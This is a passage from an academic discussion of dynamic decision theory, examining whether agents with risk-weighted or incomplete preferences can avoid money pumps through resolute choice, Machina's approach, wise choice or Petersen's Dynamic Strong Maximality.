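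A tree that Lotito takes from McClennen fails the test. The agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. She can take a ticket that pays $2,401 with probability 0.34 and $1 otherwise, or she can go on. Going on gives her a 0.34 chance to choose between $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise nothing. A sophisticated agent knows that she would choose the $2,400, so she takes the ticket. A resolute agent goes on and, if she reaches the choice, gambles on the $2,500.

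Suppose a single draw settles both branches. If the draw is favourable, the resolute agent holds a gamble, but the ticket would have paid her $2,401, which she would prefer to the gamble in a fresh choice. If the draw is unfavourable, she gets nothing, while the ticket would have paid $1. Her later self would have preferred the ticket in both cases, so the two selves have no bargain to make. This barely weakens the defence, because the sophisticated agent suffers no sure loss here and so doesn't need resolve to avoid one.

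Resolute choice also strengthens McClennen's 1988 objection to Seidenfeld's substitution test. The maxmin agent from the earlier example receives Y on tails and chooses on heads between X and a sure 0.25. In a fresh choice she is indifferent between the two. But if she is resolute, she compares them after heads as parts of plans, and those plans are worth 0.50 and 0.25. She does not regard X and 0.25 as equally good at that node, so Seidenfeld's condition doesn't require her to swap them. Seidenfeld assumed a sophisticated agent, so his argument does not apply to a resolute one unless he first shows that she ought to respect separability.

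### Machina and the risks already borne

Machina (1989) also rejected separability, but his agent never has to act against her preferences. He agreed that by node 2 the 0.89 chance of $1 million is gone. According to Lotito, he held that it is gone in the way that something consumed is gone, which does not make it irrelevant. So the agent keeps the missed branch in her original formula. At node 2 she compares "an 0.89 chance of $1 million, which I missed, and otherwise the gamble" with "an 0.89 chance of $1 million, which I missed, and otherwise $1 million". These have the same values as the plans did at node 1, so she prefers the $1 million. On this view her preferences would change only if she dropped the missed branch from the calculation.

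Lotito treats the two theories as substantially equivalent, because in trees like this one they lead to the same choices. They lead to different choices when the agent gets an offer she did not expect. Suppose she has paid 0.005 to swap the Allais lottery for a sure $1 million, the outcome with a 0.89 chance has not occurred, and someone unexpectedly offers to swap her $1 million for the gamble if she pays another 0.005. McClennen's agent has no plan for this offer, so nothing stops her from accepting and paying twice for the lottery she began with. Machina's agent still takes the missed branch into account, so she values accepting at about 0.985 and refusing at 0.995, and she refuses. Gustafsson's pumps all assume that the agent knows the tree in advance, so his argument doesn't use this difference, but an agent who wanted to avoid losses in practice would have reason to care about it.

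In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, and she prefers either to giving it to nobody. But she would rather toss a coin for it than simply hand it to one of them. This looks like a violation of independence, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either of them. After the toss, the losing child points out that the mother still prefers a toss to handing over the treat, so she ought to toss again. If she ignored the past, she would have to agree after every toss, and nobody would ever get the treat. Machina's mother refuses because the losing child has already had a fair chance.

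The mother is plainly right to refuse to toss again, but she may not be violating independence. She seems to care about fairness, and a child who wins the treat in a fair toss has not received it in the same way as a child she simply picked. *Money-Pump Arguments* counts two outcomes as different whenever a rational person could prefer one to the other, which surely holds here. Once we describe the outcomes this way, independence no longer implies that the toss is only as good as handing the treat over. Separability also does not require her to toss again, because the treat now goes to a child who won it fairly.

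To use the same defence, the risk-weighted agent would have to say that $1 million after missing a 0.89 chance is a different outcome from $1 million on its own. She might say so if, for example, losing the gamble would upset her more after such a near miss than at other times. But then an expected utility maximiser who felt the same way could make the same choices. Risk-weighted utility is for people who care about how the chances are spread even when the outcomes are the same. The mother's case doesn't show that such people should keep caring about chances that have passed.

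### Whether missed chances should matter

The decision analyst Howard Raiffa raised this question in 1968 with an urn containing 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the agent draws an orange ball, she wins a prize, Q. If she draws a white one, she chooses between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Once she has drawn a white ball, should her choice depend on what Q was?

Raiffa argues that the value of Q should not affect the choice, but it determines what Machina's agent chooses. If Q was $1 million, she takes the sure $1 million, as in the fee-paying tree. If Q was nothing, she gambles, because she prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If she has forgotten what Q was, she doesn't know what to choose, so she has a reason to look up the value of a prize she can no longer win.

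A defender could answer that the past often affects what people want. Someone who had fish for lunch may reasonably not want it for dinner. But lunch has lasting effects, such as a full stomach or a memory of the taste, and we can count those as part of the dinner's outcome. The missed prize need not have any such effects. If two people draw white balls from urns with different prizes, and neither feels regret or relief about the prize she missed, it is hard to say what one of them has reason to want that the other does not. The defender has to answer that attitudes to risk apply to the whole course of a gamble and not just to what is left of it. That answer is consistent, but it will only appeal to someone who already rejects the idea behind independence, that the parts of a gamble can be judged separately.

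It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. Suppose the risk-weighted agent lost a coin toss for $5 million the week before she faced the fee-paying tree. If she includes the toss, the plan of going on and taking $1 million at node 2 gave her an even chance of $5 million and otherwise $1 million, which is worth 1.25. The plan of going on and gambling gave her a 55% chance of $5 million, a 44.5% chance of $1 million and a 0.5% chance of nothing, which is worth about 1.29. So she should gamble, although she should take the $1 million if her history starts at node 1. An expected utility maximiser can ignore the toss, because it adds the same amount to both plans.

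There may also have been earlier tosses, and Machina's theory gives the agent no obvious point at which to stop counting past risks. In principle she would have to keep track of every risk she has ever run. She could count only the risks in the current problem, but somebody has to decide where that problem begins, and in this example that decision changes what she should do.

McClennen's agent has less to remember, because she needs to know only which plan she adopted, and her history begins when she adopted it. But this makes her choices depend on when she started planning. She would gamble at node 2 if she had made her full plan before the coin toss, but take the $1 million if she had waited until afterwards, even though the toss, the tree and her attitude to risk are the same in both cases.

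### Gustafsson's case against resoluteness

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice seems attractive only while its defenders leave the details vague. *Money-Pump Arguments* identifies six versions in the literature and rejects all of them as replies to money pumps. The versions differ in what happens to an agent when she adopts a plan.

In the version Gustafsson calls the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent's preferences don't change, and she follows the plan even though she would prefer to leave it. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational because her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about. If she prefers the gamble at node 2, she has no remaining reason to take the $1 million.

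A defender might reply that the agent has an instrumental reason to follow the plan, because it gives her something better than she would have had without it. That is true at node 1, where the alternative was $1 million minus the fee. Gustafsson answers that at node 2 the alternative is the gamble, which she prefers to the $1 million. The same answer applies to McClennen's idea of a bargain between selves. The later self is glad that her earlier self expected her to keep the bargain, but if she were choosing afresh, she would do better to break it now.

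McClennen could say that a fresh choice is the wrong standard, and that a resolute agent at node 2 actually ranks the $1 million higher because of where she is in the tree, so she isn't acting against her preferences. But this brings his view close to Machina's, and he too would have to explain why a missed chance should matter.

Two other versions change the agent when she adopts a plan. On the Revision Approach, she comes to prefer each step of the plan. On the Constraint Approach, she becomes unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds the Constraint Approach hard to believe, because people who have made a plan still seem able to break it. He also objects that both versions give her an option that was not in the original problem. At node 1, where she could originally pay the fee or go on, she can now also go on in a way that alters her later preferences or removes her later choices, and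 the tree should show this as a third option.

Once the tree includes an option for the agent to revise her preferences or limit her later choices, an exploiter can make that option expensive. In the fee-paying tree, if it costs her more than 0.005, her best plan is worth less than the 0.995 she has after paying the fee, so she pays the fee, as she would have without the option. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on a commitment device, such as a contract that penalises her for gambling. It is less convincing against someone who can simply decide on a plan and follow it, because she takes no separate step that an exploiter could charge for. But she is then following the plan without having changed her preferences or limited her options, so Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preferences applies to her.

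On the Second-Order Approach, her ordinary preferences stay the same, but she has a higher-level preference for being steadfast that overrides them. Gustafsson replies that if she cares about steadfastness, that concern belongs among her ordinary preferences, since the axioms are about what she prefers overall. This leads to the Fine-Grained Approach, on which she compares "$1 million, having kept to my plan" with "the gamble, having abandoned my plan" at node 2. She can prefer the first and still prefer the gamble to $1 million when no plan is involved. With outcomes this detailed, some of Gustafsson's trees may be impossible, because each outcome includes information about the tree that led to it.

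Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care about a plan in this way. His example is an agent who, like the coffee drinker, has cyclic preferences and prefers three lumps of sugar to one. She plans to refuse every trade and keep her one lump, and then has to turn down an offer of three. Setting the plan aside, she prefers three lumps now, as she did when she made it. So nothing supports the plan except that she once adopted it, and he holds that this is no reason to keep to it.

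The risk-weighted agent has a better answer, because her earlier preferences support her plan in a way that the coffee drinker's do not. At node 1 she prefers taking the $1 million at node 2 to gambling there, and she would even if she had never adopted either plan. Gustafsson can still ask why those earlier preferences should guide her once the 0.89 chance has gone, but for this agent his argument against caring about plans reduces to the earlier question about missed chances.

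She might instead strongly dislike paying for things she could have kept for free. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about this for its own sake, because once she has lost the chance to keep something for free, that loss is a sunk cost. A defender could answer that the dislike has to affect only her first choice, when she has not yet lost anything. Gustafsson replies that if she went on to node 2, the dislike would not affect her choice there, because she could no longer be exploited. She can therefore foresee at node 1 that she would gamble at node 2. This means the free $1 million is already out of her reach at node 1, so she has no reason to mind giving it up.

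Under the last version, the Conservative Approach, she keeps to her plan unless she prefers to leave it. This does not help an agent who strictly prefers the gamble at node 2, but it may help one with a preferential gap.

Gustafsson's objections succeed against commitment devices and against plans whose only support is that someone made them. They are less decisive against Machina's agent. To show that she is irrational at node 2, he has to assume that a chance she has missed gives her no reason to choose one way or the other, which she denies. But she then has to accept consequences that an agent who keeps independence avoids, including choosing differently because of prizes she can no longer win and having no clear place to begin her history.

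### Wise choice

Rabinowicz argues that foresight and resoluteness are compatible. Under his policy, which he calls wise choice, the agent predicts her later choices, as a sophisticated agent does, but allows that adopting a plan may change her later preferences. She adopts a plan only if she expects to be willing to carry it out once she has adopted it. He therefore rejects separability, which sophisticated choice assumes. He also rejects the resolute agent's assumption that carrying out a plan step by step is as good as having a device carry it out for her.

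In the fee-paying tree, a wise agent asks what she would prefer at node 2 if she had planned to take the $1 million. If she would then prefer to take it, she continues to node 2 and pays nothing. If she would still prefer the gamble, she pays the fee, which is better than making a resolution and breaking it. So by the standards of node 1, she does at least as well as a sophisticated agent, and sometimes better.

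Suppose she thinks there is a probability q that her resolve will hold. Going on then gives her a 0.10 × (1 − q) chance of $5 million, a 0.01 × (1 − q) chance of nothing, and $1 million otherwise. She prefers this to paying the fee only if q is above about 0.71. With a smaller fee, she would need to be more confident. An agent who knows she is weak-willed should therefore pay, even if she agrees with McClennen that being resolute would be better.

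Under wise choice, she does not act against her present preferences, since by node 2 she prefers to do what she planned. But Gustafsson's objection to the Revision Approach still applies, because preferences that she has to change to avoid a loss still look irrational. Rabinowicz can answer that her preferences always worked this way, but then they depend on her past, and he has to defend that dependence, as Machina does. If her preferences do not adjust, she makes the same choices under wise choice as under sophisticated choice and pays the fee, so wise choice cannot protect every agent who gives up independence.

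### Whether people choose resolutely

In 1998 Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published an experiment on preferences like those in the $2,400 example. They compared people who had to commit to a choice before a chance event with people who chose only after it had turned out in their favour. The two groups chose differently. If everyone were resolute, the timing should have made no difference, because a resolute agent chooses after the event what she would have planned before it.

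In a 2009 study, John Hey and Lotito used both people's decisions in trees and the values they placed on the trees to classify each person as naive, resolute or sophisticated. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. The two studies don't conflict, since a population with many naive people will respond to timing even if many others are resolute.

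We can infer little from these findings about what is rational. Sophisticated choice was rare in the second study, but nobody takes that to show that it is a mistake, just as the popularity of the Allais choices does not settle whether rationality requires independence. It is also hard to tell from someone's behaviour why she kept to a plan. She may have thought that a missed chance still mattered, as Machina's agent does, or she may not have reconsidered. The results are more useful to a wise agent who has to estimate how likely she is to keep her resolve. If she has no better evidence about herself, the number of naive people in Hey and Lotito's study is a reason to doubt that this probability reaches the 0.71 she needs.

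## Whether following a plan costs an incomplete agent less

Resolute choice protects the risk-weighted agent only if, at node 2 of the fee-paying tree, she turns down a gamble she would prefer in a fresh choice. An agent with unanimity preferences may also need a plan, because without one she might trade her sure 0.50 for a choice between X and 0.45, and then take the 0.45. But if her plan was maximal when she adopted it, she can carry it out without ever acting against a preference.

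### Why a maximal plan stays acceptable

Suppose the agent adopts a maximal plan, one that no other available plan beats on every model. The plan may lead her to a later node N, which she has some chance of reaching on every model. At N the plan prescribes c, but she could also choose d. Could she prefer d to c on every model once she reaches N?

Assume that she does. A second plan was then available at the start, the same as the first except that it prescribes d at N. On any model p,

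EUₚ(plan with d) − EUₚ(plan with c) = p(N) × [EUₚ(d, given N) − EUₚ(c, given N)].

The two plans are otherwise identical, so the other terms cancel. The bracket is positive on every model because she prefers d at N, and p(N) is also positive. The second plan is therefore better than the first on every model, so the first was not maximal.

If she holds the ticket that gives her X on heads and Y on tails, and can swap X for a sure 0.80 after heads, she will prefer to swap, because X is never worth more than 0.75. But in that case keeping X was not a maximal plan, because it is worth 0.50 and planning to swap is worth at least 0.525. If she can swap X only for S, which pays 0.40, keeping X is a maximal plan. After heads she has a gap between X and S, so she does not prefer to swap.

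This proof doesn't apply to the maxmin agent, because the model that is worst for part of a plan may not be the worst for the whole plan. She prefers S to X after heads, but planning to swap lowers the ticket's value to her. The risk-weighted agent wants to gamble at node 2 but at node 1 ranks the plan to gamble last. Both agents must either abandon their best plan or act against a strict preference.

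Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, prove a general result of this kind. Their version of backward induction works back towards the start, keeping at each node only the continuations that the choice rule permits. They show that this method always yields the same plans as comparing all the complete plans at once if the rule is maximality or E-admissibility, but not if it is maxmin. Maxmin lacks only one of the four properties that a rule needs for the two methods to agree, which is that a continuation the agent would reject at a later node can't be part of a plan she accepts at the start. The proof above establishes this property for maximality.

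They illustrate the method with someone who is going for a walk and may buy a newspaper for the weather forecast. Taking a waterproof is worth 10 to her if it rains and 15 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it doesn't. She is only partly confident in her probabilities, so she keeps a set of models. Under all of them, she should take the waterproof if the forecast is rain and leave it otherwise, so she can discard every plan to buy the paper and ignore the forecast. She should buy the paper if it costs less than 0.58 and not if it costs more than 1.58. Between those prices, her uncertainty means she may do either, but if she buys the paper she should still follow the forecast.

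### What the proof assumes

When the agent reaches N, she has to update each of her models by conditioning, which means adopting the probabilities the model already gave on the supposition that she would reach N. If she discards models instead, fewer of them have to agree, so she can acquire a new preference. For example, if she responds to heads by dropping every model that gives R a probability above 0.35, she will prefer S to X, and she will have to act against that preference to follow her plan to keep X. Adding models doesn't cause this problem, because it only makes agreement harder to reach.

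She must also have a positive probability of reaching N on every model. Otherwise the two plans are equally good on some model, and the one with the worse continuation may still be maximal. This can happen even with a single model. In an example from *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012), an expected utility maximiser considers two plans that differ only if an event of probability zero occurs. Both are worth 1.2 at the start. If the event did occur, one continuation would be worth 1.2 and the other only 1, so she could come to want to abandon a plan that she had rightly accepted.

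Her utilities have to stay the same, and her chance of reaching N must not depend on what she would do there, as it might if someone could predict her choices. An expected utility maximiser needs these conditions too.

Finally, the agent must know the decision tree in advance. If someone unexpectedly offers her 0.80 for X after heads, she will want to abandon her plan, because she never compared it with a plan that included that swap. This surprise doesn't harm her, since she gains on every model by swapping, but others could. For example, she could give up 0.50 for X and then accept an unexpected offer of 0.45 for it.

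### Why permitted steps can still add up to a loss

The proof shows that each step of a maximal plan remains acceptable, but a series of acceptable steps need not belong to any maximal plan. For example, once she has made the exchange and faces a choice between X and 0.45, she may take the 0.45, although no maximal plan ends there.

Huntley and Troffaes explain where this problem arises. They call a choice rule subtree perfect if, in any part of a tree that an acceptable plan can reach, it selects the same options whether we apply it to that part alone or to the whole tree. We can test a rule by checking only two simple kinds of tree, those where a chance event comes before the decision and those where an earlier choice does. The results below assume that every event has a positive probability on every model.

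| Rule | Chance event before the decision | Earlier choice before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Passes | Passes |
| Maxmin expected utility | Can fail | Passes |
| Maximality | Passes | Can fail |
| E-admissibility | Passes | Can fail |

Maxmin passes the test with an earlier choice because it ranks all the options, and removing some doesn't change the order of the rest. Maximality can fail that test because an option she has given up may be the only one that ruled out another. In the first money pump, 0.50 ruled out 0.45, but she no longer has the 0.50 after the exchange.

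Both departures from expected utility theory therefore fail somewhere, but with different consequences. After a chance event, the maxmin agent may find that a step of her best plan has become unacceptable. After an earlier choice, the agent who follows maximality may find that a step outside her plan has become acceptable, but every step of the plan remains acceptable too. Huntley and Troffaes cite other researchers who remark that this second kind of inconsistency is not so severe. This inconsistency also doesn't prevent her from using backward induction, since *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011) shows that a rule can support backward induction without being subtree perfect.

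The philosopher Brian Hedden devised a case with the same structure but no trader. Seamus Bradley calls it the holiday puzzle in *Pick the sugar*. One box contains tickets for a safari and another contains tickets for a scuba diving trip. You have a preferential gap between the two holidays, and adding $50 to either one wouldn't make you prefer it. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you choose a box to keep. If you put the money with the safari tickets, you may still choose scuba on Tuesday. You then have a scuba holiday without the $50, when you could have had one with it.

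An agent can pass the test with a chance event and still face other problems of this kind. Suppose she holds the ticket for X or Y and can swap either bet for S after the toss. She has a gap between S and each bet, so she may swap after either result. A plan to swap only on heads or only on tails is acceptable. But swapping whichever way the toss lands gives her 0.40 for certain, while never swapping is worth 0.50 on every model. To avoid this, she needs a single plan that covers both results.

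### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), an article written with AI agents in mind, Petersen proposes a rule that prevents these losses. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if her preferences never force a sure loss on her, and opportunistic if she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable.

Richard Bradley (2015) proposed Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices, in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another. She then eliminates any option she considers exactly as good as one she has eliminated. The second step matters only if her preferences are not transitive, so the rule is the same as maximality for an agent with unanimity preferences, which are transitive.

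Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this test to plans and adds a condition about the past. At any node, she may follow a plan if

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available; and
- no other plan that passes this test was more choiceworthy earlier, in the sense that it was acceptable then and this one was not.

The second condition only chooses among plans that have already passed the first, so the rule never tells her to act against a preference.

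In the first money pump, under the rule, she may keep the 0.50 or plan to exchange it and then take X. If she makes the exchange, X and 0.45 both pass the first condition. But of the two, only taking X was acceptable at the start, so she has to take X.

The Precaution Money Pump offers her 0.45, then 0.40, then X, then X minus 0.05, in exchange for the same 0.50. The maximal plans are to wait for X and to refuse all four offers. If she reaches the last offer, she has to refuse it, because neither plan includes taking X minus 0.05. Refusing the first offer can therefore leave her only with X or 0.50. Neither is worse than 0.45, and 0.50 is better. So cautious reasoning, which previously led her to accept the first offer, now leads her to refuse it.

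*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves results for myopic, naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. If nothing is uncertain, even a myopic agent who follows Strong Maximality is unexploitable, because her strict preferences contain no cycles. To be opportunistic as well, she has to look ahead and use the dynamic rule. A naive agent who does so can safely reconsider her plan at every node, because she will accept the same plans that she accepted at the start. When some events are uncertain, this result holds only if their probabilities don't depend on what she plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent doesn't need that restriction, provided that she handles gaps the way Rabinowicz handled ties, but Strong Maximality alone is not enough for her. A resolute agent is safe as soon as she adopts a maximal plan.

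### Whether the past may settle a gap

The rule violates separability. In a fresh choice between X and 0.45, the agent may take either, but if she traded away 0.50 to reach this choice, she has to take X. McClennen's and Machina's agents also let the past affect their choices, so it may seem unfair to object to them but not to her.

But the incomplete agent gives up less than the resolute risk-weighted agent does. We can weaken separability to require only that the past never lead an agent to choose something she would reject in a fresh choice. The incomplete agent satisfies this weaker principle, because her past only rules out some of the options she could permissibly choose afresh. The resolute risk-weighted agent violates it when she takes the $1 million at node 2. Bradley quotes Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's objection that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil a plan would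 defy the very notion of preference. That objection applies to the risk-weighted agent but not to someone who follows her plan when she has no preference between the options.

Adam Elga's objection, which Bradley also discusses, is harder to answer. Elga finds it problematic if what rationality requires of an agent changes while her options and current preferences stay the same, as it can under the dynamic rule. Bradley rejects the reply that "scuba after putting the money with the safari tickets" is a separate option from "scuba", because the two differ only in their history, and if separability is true, their history can't justify treating them differently.

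The pair of cases in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* raises the same difficulty. In both cases the agent chooses between X and 0.50, but the rule requires her to keep whichever she already holds, because of what she turned down to get it. According to the paper, she may settle a gap in this way but does not have to.

A defender could accept this and treat Dynamic Strong Maximality as a policy the agent may adopt rather than a requirement of rationality. It would still protect her from the first money pump, and she would never have to override a preference to follow it. But this is a weaker reply to the Precaution Money Pump. Gustafsson's cautious agent guards against every choice she could rationally make later. If the rule is only a policy, she could rationally break it at the last offer, so she would have to pay at the start unless she may rely on her prediction that she will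 follow the policy. The defender therefore has to claim either that the past can bind the agent when she has a gap or that she may trust well-founded predictions about herself. The second claim is easier to defend, since sophisticated agents have to predict their own choices anyway.

### Remembering what she passed up

To follow the rule, she has to remember what she has turned down. If she forgets that she once had 0.50, she may take the 0.45. Huntley and Troffaes raise a similar objection to rules that are not subtree perfect. An agent who uses one may have to consider options she refused and events that never happened, and she may have to solve the whole problem again if the decision tree changes midway.

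This burden is greater when a later choice comes as a surprise. Martin Peterson objected that planning can't protect someone who did not anticipate the choice and so made no plan for it. Bradley gives this objection little weight, because it is unclear when we should expect people to be coherent about options they did not know they would have. Petersen extends the rule to such cases. The agent adds the new part of the tree to the old one and judges her plans from the original starting point. Suppose she chooses X over 0.50, expecting no further choices, and someone then offers her 0.45 for X. She has to refuse, because 0.45 is worse than the 0.50 she gave up.

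Even under the extended rule, she can miss a better result if she takes 0.50 without knowing that the path to X also offers 0.55. But an agent who was indifferent between 0.50 and X could make the same mistake, so we should blame her ignorance of the tree, not her incomplete preferences.

She could reduce the burden by following a single model throughout, because she would not need to know what she turned down. But she would then choose exactly as an expected utility maximiser does.

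### Whether she now acts as if her preferences were complete

Some critics think Petersen's rule has the same drawback. John Wentworth, who together with David Lorell had argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into dominated strategies, raised this objection in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. As he understands the rule, the agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as though she had complete preferences that fit it. Petersen uses the word "trammelling" for the way repeated choices might shrink the set of options an agent may choose. In Wentworth's view, the rule moves all the trammelling to the beginning rather than avoiding it.

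Petersen replies by distinguishing what an agent may choose, what she must choose and what she does choose. For example, suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it had to choose the hay. It could just as well have gone to the water.

No complete ranking fits everything the agent may do. If we treated her as indifferent between 0.50 and X, we would wrongly predict that she always takes X in a new choice between X and 0.45.

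This answers Wentworth if the question is whether her preferences are really incomplete, but not if it is how she will behave in one long tree, where she follows only one plan and the gaps in her preferences may never show. Even so, she need not resemble an expected utility maximiser who uses one of her models. When the options are X, Y and S, under maximality she may plan to take S, which is not the best option on any model. Under E-admissibility she resembles such a maximiser more closely, because every acceptable plan is best on at least one model and its later steps are best on that same model.

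Petersen proves limits on trammelling when a decision tree grows unexpectedly. If no new outcomes appear, the agent's choice stays as open as it was. If new outcomes appear, at least as many outcomes remain open as there are comparability classes. A comparability class is a group of outcomes that the agent can compare with each other but not with anything outside the group.

The second result assumes that comparability is transitive, but unanimity preferences violate this assumption. The agent can compare X with a sure 0.80, and 0.80 with 0.50, but she can't compare X with 0.50. So her options don't divide into separate classes, and the guarantee doesn't apply to her. Suppose she chooses X over a sure 0.74 and then gets unexpected offers for it. Under the extended rule, she has to refuse every sum below 0.74. Before that choice, she couldn't compare X with any sum from 0.25 to 0.75, so she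 was free to accept or refuse any of them. Now, as long as she holds X, she has that freedom only for sums from 0.74 to 0.75.

None of this makes the agent worse off by her own standards, so it doesn't count against the claim that incomplete preferences are safe. It matters more if her behaviour is supposed to reflect the gaps in her preferences, for example because an AI agent is meant to stay neutral about whether people shut it down.

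### Norms that bind across time

Bradley presents the holiday puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: preferences can be incomplete, an agent may choose any option if she prefers no alternative to it, and it is irrational to leave the $50 behind on Tuesday. Elga and Peterson give up the first claim. Bradley gives up the second, and so must anyone who regards Dynamic Strong Maximality as a requirement.

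Hedden seems to give up the third. He defends time-slice rationality, the view that every rational norm concerns an agent at a single time and that what she should do depends only on her mental state at that time. On this view, an agent isn't irrational for leaving the $50 behind, because on Tuesday she is choosing between two holidays she can't rank. Someone could restate Petersen's rule in terms of what the agent now remembers, which is part of her present mental state. But Hedden could still ask why that memory should matter to her if it doesn't affect her preferences.

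Another response is that choosing changes the agent's mental state. The philosopher Sarah Moss proposes that an agent who makes a decision identifies with one of the complete rankings that her incomplete preferences allow. If she continues to identify with it, she takes the box with the money. J. Robert G. Williams suggests that choosing an option may make her confident that it was among the best. Either way, her present mental state explains why she keeps to her plan. But Williams's suggestion suits some gaps in her preferences better than others. If she can't decide between X and 0.50 because she doesn't know how likely R is, choosing X gives her no evidence about R. If she dropped the models on which R is unlikely merely because she had bet on it, she might go on to accept other bets that she had no good reason to prefer.

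If Hedden is right that no norms bind across time, we can't call an agent irrational just because her choices add up to a loss. That applies to the maxmin and risk-weighted agents as well as the incomplete one, so Seidenfeld's contrast between them can't depend on whether the sequence of choices is irrational. But each agent may still want to avoid the loss, and here they differ in practice. The incomplete agent can avoid it by keeping to a maximal plan, which none of her later selves will prefer to abandon. The risk-weighted agent in the fee-paying tree needs her later self to turn down the gamble, and that self has no reason to do so if every norm concerns only the present.

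## How the rule for settling gaps can bring the problem back

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses by following a maximal plan, but she often has several such plans and still has to pick one. The same is true of single choices. If her options are X (the bet on R), Y (the bet against R) and S (the sure 0.40), all three are maximal, and her preferences don't tell her which to take. She needs some further rule or habit, and with the wrong one she can lose what she gained by keeping independence.

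### Picking the best worst case

A cautious agent might choose the maximal option whose lowest expected utility is highest. X and Y can each be worth as little as 0.25, so she takes S. Her preferences still have gaps, but she makes the same choice as the maxmin agent, who ranks all options by their worst case from the start. The two always choose alike because the option with the best worst case is always maximal. Any option that beat it on every model would have a higher minimum.

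So her choices violate independence, and the forced loss returns. If she holds the ticket for X or Y, her preferences allow her to refuse the exploiter's fee and keep X after heads. But she knows she will apply her cautious rule and swap X for S, so she pays the fee, just as the maxmin agent does.

She can avoid the problem by using the rule only once, to choose among complete plans at the start. Refusing the fee and keeping X has a worst case of 0.50, so she adopts that plan. Because the plan is maximal, she will never prefer to leave it, whereas a resolute maxmin agent has to keep X while preferring S. But she must give up separability, since after heads she keeps X only because she planned to.

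Some of the cautious rule's choices look bad even when the agent chooses only once. Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, considers a coin that might have any bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny sum whatever happens. The second bet is better only if the coin is almost certain to land heads on every toss or almost certain to land tails. But the cautious agent chooses it, because its worst case is the tiny sum and the first bet's worst case is nothing.

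Giving the best case some weight doesn't restore independence. If she gives the worst case a weight of 0.8 and the best case 0.2, X scores 0.35 and she takes S. The coin toss for X or Y still scores 0.50, while the toss for S or Y scores only 0.375.

### Why caution leads to maxmin

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, show that maxmin is the only complete ranking that fills the gaps in a certain cautious way. They start with an agent who has unanimity preferences and place two conditions on the ranking she uses to complete them:

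- Consistency: if one option is at least as good as another on every model, she ranks it at least as high.
- Default to certainty: if an uncertain option is not at least as good as a sure thing on every model, she ranks the sure thing strictly higher.

X shows why these conditions lead to maxmin. It is worth at least 0.25 on every model, so consistency requires her to rank it at least as high as a sure 0.25. But for any sure amount above 0.25, X is worth less than that amount on some model, so default to certainty requires her to rank the sure amount above X. If her ranking is continuous, she must therefore rank X equal to a sure 0.25, which is its lowest expected utility. The same reasoning applies to every option.

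Gilboa and colleagues call the unanimity ranking objectively rational and the maxmin ranking subjectively rational. Roughly, a choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince her that it is wrong. On this view, Bewley's agent and the maxmin agent can be the same person, with the unanimity ranking describing what she can justify to everyone and the maxmin ranking describing what she does when she has to act.

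She can resist the theorem by rejecting default to certainty, which is so cautious that it makes her take a sure 0.26 over a bet that might be worth 0.75. But a less cautious ranking may not help. Suppose she settles every gap with a complete, transitive and continuous ranking that agrees with all her unanimity preferences. If that ranking also satisfies independence, an extension of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that she maximises expected utility. Her probability for R must then lie between 0.25 and 0.75, since otherwise she would sometimes go against a unanimous preference. So the ranking either violates independence or amounts to following one of her models.

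### Levi's order

Levi also uses worst cases, which he calls security, but only to choose among the options that E-admissibility permits. When X, Y and S are all available, he first rules out S because it is not E-admissible. X and Y have the same worst case, so the agent may take either, whereas the maxmin agent would take neither.

If only X and S are available, though, both are E-admissible and she takes S because its worst case is better. She may therefore choose X from all three options but not from X and S alone. Bradley compares this to a diner who orders chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that there is no more fish, and switches to steak. Part of the explanation is that E-admissibility, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out, does not compare options in pairs. S can be E-admissible when only one of the bets is available, whichever it is, but not when both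 are.

This protects Levi's agent only when the right third option is available. When she has only two options and can't rank them, both are E-admissible, so she chooses by security, as the maxmin agent does. In the tree with the ticket, she never has more than two options at a node. She foresees that she will swap X for S after heads, so she pays the fee.

That is a problem for anyone who wants Levi's theory both to be dynamically safe and to explain Ellsberg's case. E-admissibility alone only permits the usual choices in that case, and Levi needs security to select them. Once he adds it, an agent who chooses node by node can face a forced loss, paying for something she could have kept for free. She still passes Seidenfeld's substitution test, because two options with the same expected utility on every model also have the same worst case.

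Another way to settle gaps is to minimise regret. Under a rule Bradley considers, the agent works out the most each option could fall short of the best available one on any model, then picks the option for which this shortfall is smallest. In a choice between X and S, X could fall short by 0.15 and S by 0.35, so she takes X. She takes Y over S for the same reason. But if all three are available, X and Y could each fall short by 0.50 and S by only 0.35, so she takes S. In the ticket tree she would keep X and pay nothing, but her choices depend on what else is on offer, in an even odder way than those of Levi's agent.

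### Following one model or picking arbitrarily

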